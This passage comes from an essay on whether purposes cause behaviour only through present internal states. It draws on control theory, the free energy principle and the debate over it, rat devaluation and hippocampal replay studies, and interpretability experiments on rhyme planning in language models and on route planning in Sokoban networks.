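The engineer solves the equation from t = 9 back to t = 0, but she does so at her desk before the cart moves. Unlike a ball's end point, the resulting rule can also correct for a disturbance. If the wheels slip and the cart has gone only 5 metres after 5 seconds instead of 10, the rule gives a new speed of (20 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 3 metres per second. The physicist had to write down a different end point for the ball after the gust, but the cart's target stays at 20 because it is a number in the controller, not the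 place where the cart ends up.

The Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues found another method in the same decade. It uses a quantity p, which measures how the remaining cost changes with the cart's position. For this cart, the method requires that u = −p at every moment, that p never changes, and that p(9) = x(9) − 20 at the final time. Since the speed is constant, x(9) = 9u, so −u = 9u − 20 and u = 2.

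This is the closest planning comes to a path fixed at both ends. In the calculation, a condition at nine seconds determines the speed at zero seconds, much as an end point did when combined with the Euler–Lagrange equation. But x(9) is the position the engineer's model predicts. Suppose the motor is weak, so that the cart moves at half the speed she sets, and the cart has no sensor to detect this. It ends up at 9 metres, where x(9) − 20 is −11, not −2. The real cart doesn't meet the final condition, but she still set the speed at 2.

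We can also keep a later event the same and vary only the information about it. Suppose somebody moves the mark from 20 metres to 25 metres after 5 seconds.

| What the controller has | Speed in the first 5 seconds | Speed in the last 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 throughout | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 20, corrected to 25 when the mark moves | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 25 from the start, because somebody announced the move | 2.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |

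The mark moves the same way in all three cases. The cart's early speed differs only when the controller starts with a different number.

### Supposing success and inferring the deed

A third method, "planning as inference", comes from robotics. An undated seminar abstract from Imperial College London describes it as imagining that the goal has already been achieved and then inferring which actions most probably brought it about.

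Suppose the woman can go to the shop, which would get her milk with probability 0.8, or ask a neighbour, which would get her milk with probability 0.2. Before she takes the goal into account, she treats the two deeds as equally likely. She then supposes that there is milk in the kitchen and applies Bayes's rule:

P(shop, given milk) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Her sister would do the same calculation if she found milk in the kitchen the next morning and wondered where it had come from. The sister would have real milk as evidence, whereas the woman has only imagined some. The woman could get 0.8 on Monday and set out even if no milk ever reached the kitchen.

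Imagined evidence also supports fewer conclusions than real evidence. If the sister learned that the milk came from the shop, she could infer that the shop had been open. The woman must not infer this from milk she has only imagined, or she would become certain that nothing stood in the way of her plan. She can use the calculation to choose what to do, but not to change her belief about whether the shop is open.

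She still has to turn the 0.8 into a decision. If she chose at random, going to the shop with probability 0.8 and asking the neighbour with probability 0.2, she would get milk with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, whereas always choosing the shop would give her 0.8. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If past habit made asking the neighbour four times as likely as going to the shop, the calculation would give each action a probability of one half, although the shop is still the better choice.

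Some robots plan in a similar way. *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference* (Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier planners in which an engineer specifies the sensor reading wanted at the last step. A learned model predicts where a trial sequence of movements would lead, and the planner uses the error at the last step to correct the earlier steps. Suppose a robot should end up 9 metres away and its trial plan is three moves of 2 metres. The model predicts 6 metres, so the planner lengthens each move by a metre. The planner calculates the 3-metre error from the wanted position and the predicted one, before the robot moves. If the floor then turns out to be slippery, the plan will still have been three moves of 3 metres.

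Matsumoto and colleagues extend this to goals that are not final states. They point out that a person may get up early to run, which is an ongoing activity. They trained a simulated robot to circle an object repeatedly, and a humanoid robot to keep lifting an object and putting it down. Such goals are hard to fit into the variational reading of plans, because no particular end point defines a run. Although they place their work in a teleological framework, their robots plan from past observations, a learned model and a goal that somebody has given them.

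### Free energy

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a much more general theory on the same link between planning and inference. According to his free energy principle, anything with a suitable boundary between itself and its surroundings can be described as if it were inferring what is outside. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, define free energy as

F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) || P(s, given o)]

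Here o is what the system observes and s is the hidden state of the world. The first term, called surprisal, is large when the system's model assigns the observation a low probability. Q is the system's present belief about the world, and the KL term measures how far Q is from the belief that the evidence supports. The KL term is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

Suppose the woman thinks the shop is equally likely to be open or shut, and then sees that its window is dark. A window is dark with probability 0.2 if the shop is open and 0.8 if it is shut, so the probability of a dark window was 0.5 and the surprisal is ln 2, or 0.69. If she doesn't change her belief, the KL term is 0.22 and F is 0.92. If she changes it to 80% shut, as the evidence supports, the KL term falls to zero and F falls to 0.69. To reduce F further, she would have to change what she observes.

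Agents do this in active inference, the part of the theory that deals with behaviour. An animal that is too warm can conclude that it is hot, or it can move into the shade until, as Beni and Friston put it, its temperature returns to what was predicted. "Predicted" here means close to "wanted". An animal that had learned only from the weather would predict a hot afternoon, so the theory has to give it another expectation, of being cool, which a hot afternoon doesn't correct. That may be a good way to build a model, but it uses one word for both expecting and wanting, which differed when the woman went out in the rain.

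For future behaviour, the theory uses expected free energy, which is the expected cost of a course of action minus the information it is expected to bring. Both quantities are averages over outcomes that the agent's model predicts. In Beni and Friston's example, a woman adds cool milk to her tea so that it won't burn her tongue. She may first take a careful sip, which has a small cost but reduces her uncertainty about the temperature.

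### Cooling tea and people who plan

Beni and Friston use the theory to distinguish people and other animals that plan from processes that merely follow paths of least action, such as a cooling cup of tea or evolution by natural selection. The planners' models have "temporal depth", meaning that they represent what would follow from different things the planner might do. Beni and Friston write that people can have goals but the weather can't. The biologist Ernst Mayr had already distinguished processes that end somewhere because of natural laws from purposeful behaviour, such as that of lionesses who split into two groups, one to attack and the other to cut off the prey's escape.

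They accept that one might loosely say the future causes the past in a planner, but add that this "does not imply that the future genuinely influences the past". The agent's present internal states represent possible outcomes and influence what it does. Friston's theory therefore does not support the idea that the future acts through agents, although it shares some of that idea's language.

The phrase "path of least action" could suggest an end point, as it did for the ball. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, mean something different by it. They describe a system by a rule for how it changes, plus random disturbances:

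dx/dt = f(x) + ω

The "action" of a path is a measure of how improbable it is, not the action integral of mechanics. Suppose tea at 80 °C stands in a room at 20 °C and loses a tenth of the temperature difference every minute, apart from small random disturbances caused by draughts. Without disturbances, it cools to 74 °C after one minute and 68.6 °C after two. In a simple version of the measure, a path's action is half the sum of its squared disturbances, so this path has an action of 0. If a disturbance of one degree leaves the tea at 75 °C after the first minute, and it then cools undisturbed to 69.5 °C, that path has an action of ½ and is less probable.

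The path of least action is therefore the one the tea follows when nothing disturbs it. The starting temperature and the rule determine that path, with no need for a final temperature. This version of least action supports the variational reading even less than the ball did. Having such a measure isn't a sign of purpose either, since one exists for any rule of this form, much as an action integral existed for the made-up law about rising balls.

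Friston and colleagues use the term "strange particles" for systems whose actions affect their internal states only through their senses, so that they have to infer their own actions. They suggest that such systems may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour. But a thermostat's heater also affects its switch only through the air and the thermometer, and the thermostat doesn't compare possible futures. Temporal depth seems to be what separates planners from tea, and one can describe it without free energy, as with the controller that could close the window.

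### The dispute over the mathematics

Part of the case for the free energy principle is that it applies widely. Friston and colleagues use a single quantity to derive both the rule of avoiding expected costs, which is central to decision theory, and the rule of choosing the most informative experiment, which statisticians use. They see the principle as removing sharp lines between physics, biology and psychology. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues criticise the principle in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), but acknowledge that it has inspired influential models of how brains process what they see and how people make decisions.

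The technical criticism concerns the step from physics to inference. The theory divides a system into external, sensory, active and internal states. The sensory and active states form a boundary called a Markov blanket. If you know the state of the blanket, learning the external states gives you no further information about the internal ones. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that papers had defined this boundary in different ways. Some required that the inside and outside not influence each other directly, and others that they be statistically independent once the state of the boundary is known. Biehl and his colleagues found systems that met only the first definition and systems that met only the second.

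Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the original theorem, which held that such systems always behave as if they were reducing a free energy. Under one set of added assumptions, the senses could not directly influence the internal states, and the active states could not directly influence the outside. The four kinds of state would then form a chain in which the world affects the senses, the senses affect the muscles and only the muscles affect the brain. They doubted that the sensory and active states could still be called by those names.

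Aguilera and colleagues tested the theory on the simplest systems they could find, in which every influence is weak and proportional to its cause. The theory's conditions held only in a narrow range of cases. These cases required the agent and its environment to influence each other in the same way, which is very unusual in living things such as cells.

They also object that even when the conditions hold, the free energy describes an average that may reveal little about what the system is doing. A child's swing, for example, passes its lowest point moving forwards half the time and backwards the other half, so its average velocity there is zero even though it never stops there. To know which way it is moving, one has to know where it has just been. The free energy gradient likewise averages over different histories that lead to the same state of the boundary. In simulations by Aguilera and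 colleagues, the motion calculated from this gradient drifted away from the real motion even when the random disturbances were tiny. In one case, the real system spiralled in towards a resting point while the average pointed outwards.

Defenders of the principle conceded part of this. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that the critics had found an ambiguity in earlier papers, but said the critics had misunderstood how surprisal and free energy are related. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called two of the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the usual version, about the probabilities of states, does not suit certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version about whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power.

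Friston and colleagues worked out such a version. It answers some of the criticism, because it no longer assumes that the system has settled into a steady pattern and because a path includes the history that an average over states leaves out. But the link with inference now comes largely from defining the system's belief as the one its boundary's history supports. This definition makes the KL term zero, so free energy equals surprisal, and Friston and colleagues call the proof "straightforward by construction". Biehl and colleagues had already remarked that a similar definition would make the original theorem trivially true.

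The definition requires that different histories at the boundary lead to different internal paths. Anyone who knew the internal path could then work out what had happened at the boundary, and from that the best guess about the outside. But someone could also estimate a room's temperature from the shape of the metal strip in a thermostat, and that doesn't show that the thermostat has inferred anything.

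### Whether free energy is a cause

Friston and colleagues ask whether minimising free energy explains a system's internal workings or only describes them. They answer that nobody can observe internal states from outside the boundary, so one can say only that it "looks as if" the system is inferring what is outside. This claim may be too modest for brains, since neuroscientists do record from inside them.

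*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, goes from a system's dynamics to an equivalent variational formulation, and then to a Bayesian interpretation of that formulation. If the dynamics and the variational formulation are equivalent, they predict the same behaviour, and free energy cannot be a further cause alongside the forces and signals that the dynamics already include.

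A scientist can also use the mathematics to propose that a particular animal has a certain model of its surroundings, certain preferences and a certain way of comparing courses of action. Biehl and colleagues say that their objections do not affect work that assumes such an agent from the start. This kind of proposal is a claim that certain present states of the animal cause its behaviour, and it could be false. The evidence for it has to come from the animal, because the general principle is supposed to hold whatever is inside the animal.

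The mathematics of a system's behaviour doesn't determine whether the system stores its goal. Imagine one cart that stores the number 20 and calculates its speed as (20 − x)/(10 − t), and another that looks up its speed in a list, copied from the first cart by an engineer, with an entry for every position and time. Wherever they start and however their wheels slip, the carts move in the same way, and the same value function describes both. But if somebody changes the 20 to 25 in the first cart, it will set off at 2.5 metres per second, while the second cart has no such number to change.

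## Experiments that separate a goal from its representation

Experimenters have run tests like the two-cart test on rats, language models and a program that plays a puzzle game. They change the agent's internal representation of the goal and see whether its behaviour changes too.

The present-state view predicts that an agent's behaviour should change if an experimenter alters the agent's representation of an outcome but not the outcome itself. It also predicts that altering only the outcome should have no effect on behaviour until the agent gets evidence of the change. The courier's first move fit this pattern when his map didn't match the road.

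The second prediction is the more telling one, because someone who believes that later outcomes help to cause behaviour can accept the first.

### Rats and the food that made them ill

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They also gave the rats another food that did not require pressing. In a separate stage, they paired one of the two foods with illness. Experimenters usually do this by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, and repeating the procedure until the rat refuses the food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the other food.

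With a second food, the experimenters could make every rat ill. If illness only made rats sluggish, both groups would have slowed down equally.

The absence of food in the test matters even more. If pellets had arrived, a rat could have pressed the lever, tasted something it now found disgusting, and pressed less from then on. A behaviourist could have explained that as punishment, without supposing that the rat expected anything. But no rat had ever pressed the lever and then received a pellet it disliked. To press less, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Later events cannot explain the difference between the groups either, because pressing brought neither group anything during the test.

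Another experiment comes close to testing the second prediction. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry, again without providing food. Pellets are worth less to a less hungry rat, but the rats pressed as much as before unless they had previously eaten those pellets when they were not hungry. The drop in value changed their behaviour only if they had already experienced it.

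This result also corrects a careless version of the present-state view. The pressing depended on the rat's estimate of how good the pellets would be, which was out of date. That estimate is a present state, but so is hunger, and one might wrongly expect a change in hunger to change the pressing directly.

Some rats keep pressing the lever even after they have had the chance to learn that the food is no longer worth having. Psychologists call this a habit. It resembles the cart with the list, because the situation triggers the response, which does not depend on any record of the goal's present value. Someone who watched only the training could not tell a habit from pressing that depends on the pellets' value, since in both cases the rat presses the lever and eats.

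Long training can produce habits. In the first experiments by Dickinson and colleagues, eating pellets while not hungry had no reliable effect on how much overtrained rats later pressed the lever. In their last experiment, the rats ate more pellets while not hungry, and this did affect their later pressing, even after overtraining. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, had already reported a result that conflicts with any simple rule that more practice produces habits. Rats also tend to stay sensitive to the food's value when more presses bring more food. They form habits more readily when the lever delivers food only after a varying wait, so that pressing faster gains them little.

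### Paths in the hippocampus

Devaluation experiments show that a rat has some representation of the food, but not what that representation is like or where in the brain it is. Brain recordings provide more detail. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which is active mainly when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire within a fraction of a second in the order they would if it ran along a path.

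The review *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes an experiment that Pfeiffer and Foster published in 2013. In an open arena, rats alternated between searching at random and going to a spot where they had recently learned to expect a reward. The spot changed every day, and most trips to it had a combination of start and end points that was new to the rat. When a rat was away from the spot, the replay sequences tended strongly to begin at the rat's location and end at the goal.

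These sequences end at a place where the rat had already found food, although they look very much like paths fixed at both ends, by the rat's position and by its goal. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* presents a computer model of how a brain might produce such a path without help from the future, by combining a stored memory of the goal with the way activity spreads through the network. The model generates new routes across familiar ground, although it has stored no individual routes. It shows that present states could be enough, but not that rats use this mechanism.

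Other recordings link the sequences to what animals do next. The same review reports that once Singer and colleagues' rats were choosing correctly at a fork in a maze more than 85% of the time, the sequences just before the choice followed the correct path more often than the wrong one. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* describes sequences that reached further ahead of rats as they learned where the reward was, even on trials when the rats then went to the wrong place.

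*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) examined the three seconds before animals set off, while they were still standing at the start. The recorded sequences differed according to where the animals were about to go. The researchers could sort the recordings only after seeing where each animal went, but each recording was complete before the animal moved.

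None of these recordings shows that a sequence determines where the animal goes. Another part of the brain might choose the destination, and the hippocampus might merely reflect the choice. To find out, experimenters have to disrupt the hippocampus. One such study, *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, gives its main result in its title. If animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus, they do not need its sequences for that task, and some other present state must be guiding them.

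The finding does not show what happens when the goal is new each day, as it was for Pfeiffer and Foster's rats. Disabling the whole hippocampus is also a crude test, because it removes much else along with the sequences. A better test would be to alter a single sequence so that it ended at the wrong spot, and see whether the rat went there.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Such precise changes are difficult to make in a brain but routine in a computer program, where an experimenter can read and reset every number. A language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote such lines word by word,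 without much forethought.

The researchers found patterns of activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, so that the line described the hunger as "a powerful habit" instead of using a simile. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a pattern for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the same kind of change at any other point had no effect on the rhyme.

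This result cleanly supports the first prediction, because only the representation of the last word differed, while the first line and the rest of the program stayed the same. The second prediction also holds, almost trivially. If someone stops the program one word before the end, the rhyme never appears, but the earlier words are already on the screen.

The Anthropic researchers found such patterns in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, add that the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one model, and that outsiders cannot repeat the work because they have no access to the model's internals. They tested 23 models that anyone can download. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they measured a model's average activity at the end of lines with each sound. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two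 averages to the model's activity at a single point, the end of the first line.

This usually changed the rhyme. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was pushed towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for lines written under the push as for ordinary ones.

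Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical. They say that a model plans only if a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. Their simplest case is a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. Of the five models they tested, all from one family, only the largest usually got "an" right. When they removed its representation of the later word, the model did worse. Strengthening the same kind of representation often improved the models that had failed.

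On couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found only half of what they required. They could switch the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words written under the switch led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues' result, though the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, and a strong push could hide any help from the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line instead, which tests more directly what those words contribute.

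Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a model can contain information about a coming rhyme without using it. They first trained a simple classifier to predict the rhyming word from a model's activity at the line break, and it did well on the largest model in each of three families. Then they ran each model on a line with a different rhyme, copied its activity at one point, and substituted it for the activity from the original line. If the model used the information at that point, its rhyme should have changed.

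| Model | Rhyme changed after a swap at the last word of the first line | Rhyme changed after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma relied on information at the line break. The other two models retrieved the rhyme from the last word of the first line, such as "fright". That word was already written, whereas Claude's "rabbit" represented a word still to come. The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of lines with 20 attempts each, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large to be an accident of sampling. Maar and colleagues likewise found that changes at the line break had a strong effect in only two of their models, Gemma-3-27B and a smaller Gemma.

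The same caution applies to the hippocampus. Decoding a rat's destination from its place cells doesn't by itself show that their activity guides the rat there. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen and Llama too, but their swaps showed that this representation had almost no effect on the rhyme those models produced.

### A plan for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers had not given it a model of the game or a method for planning.

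Bush and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the classifiers' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the player had moved much. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it. This resembles the courier who worked backwards from D, except that nobody had taught the network to do it. The targets it started from were squares already on the board, although no box was standing on them yet.

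The experimenters then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They changed its activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route as a step along that route. The board stayed the same. They tried this at each of the network's three layers, on 200 levels where the routes were for the player and 200 where they were for a box. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size in random directions.

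| Layer changed | Player took the long route: planned change | Player took the long route: random change | Box took the long route: planned change | Box took the long route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random changes also produced a fair number of detours, and their success varied widely between attempts. The planned change has a modest advantage for boxes at the first layer and a large one elsewhere.

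In the examples the experimenters show, the network made a new plan around the change, filling in the rest of the long route on squares where they had written nothing. This counts against the objection that they had simply forced the first step, after which the network had little choice.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a similar network stores its routes in particular groups of numbers, one kind for each direction of movement. At each step they erased what 59 of these groups had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute them from the board alone. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did the same to a random 37 of the route groups, and by 10.5% when they did it to 37 groups that did not store routes. They found the same kind of structure in four other networks that had learned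 the game separately.

Replacing a plan is a more specific test than erasing it, because a player that can't remember its plan will do badly at almost anything that takes many steps. If a player walks the long way round because someone has marked the short way "never" in its plan, it is following what the plan represents.

In some of the levels that Bush and colleagues designed, walls appear partway through and block the obvious route. The network can still form a workable plan on these levels. But until the wall appears, the network receives the same board as it would if no wall were coming, so it has no information from which to calculate a different plan.

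### What would count against the present-state view

Someone who thinks purposes explain behaviour in a distinct way, without being causes, can accept all of these results. Sehon identifies a person's purpose by asking what she would have done in other circumstances, and devaluation is a careful way of asking this about a rat. He could say that rats that stop pressing the lever once they dislike the pellets had been pressing it to get pellets. The experiments also show what causes the pressing, but he never claimed to explain its causes.

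Habits even give his side some support. Suppose an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets that it would now refuse to eat. By Wright's formula, the rat may still be pressing for pellets, because it presses as a result of having got pellets that way before. A purpose then seems to explain the pressing, although no representation of the pellets' present value guides it. A defender of the present-state view can answer that the rat has only the remains of a purpose, or that past pellets explain the habit. With either answer, the defender gives up the idea that every explanation by a goal is short for an explanation by a representation of that goal.

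The experiments do less to decide between the present-state view and the variational reading, because on both views an agent's behaviour should change when its goal does. They do show that experimenters can change an agent's goal by changing something inside the agent, as they did in the Sokoban program by altering a few groups of numbers.

Strong evidence against the present-state view would have to involve the order of events. Suppose an experimenter runs the devaluation experiment with its last two stages swapped. She first trains 200 rats to press a lever for pellets. On Monday she gives each rat ten minutes with the lever, without food, and counts the presses. On Tuesday she tosses a coin for each rat. If it lands heads, she pairs that rat's pellets with illness; otherwise she leaves the rat alone.

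The present-state view predicts that the "heads" rats pressed as often on Monday as the "tails" rats, apart from chance differences. If they had pressed noticeably less, and other laboratories found the same with coins tossed by people who had not seen the counts, that would be strong evidence against the view. The coin serves the same purpose here as the neighbour's coin in the kitchen example.

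The test can be stricter with a program. An experimenter can save a copy of the Sokoban network in the middle of a level and run it twice from there, with the same random numbers if it uses any, and have a wall appear after ten moves in only one of the runs. Every number in the two runs should be identical until the wall appears. A single earlier move that suited the coming wall, and that nobody could trace to a fault or a leak of information, would be hard to explain from present states.

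Failing to find a representation in one place is a much less serious problem for the view that goals act through present states. When animals reach a familiar goal without a working hippocampus, or when rhyme information at the line break does not affect Qwen's output, a defender can say that some other present state is responsible. That reply would be too easy if it could explain any result, but it could not explain a difference in Monday's presses that matched Tuesday's coin tosses, because the rats' state on Monday could match the tosses only by luck.
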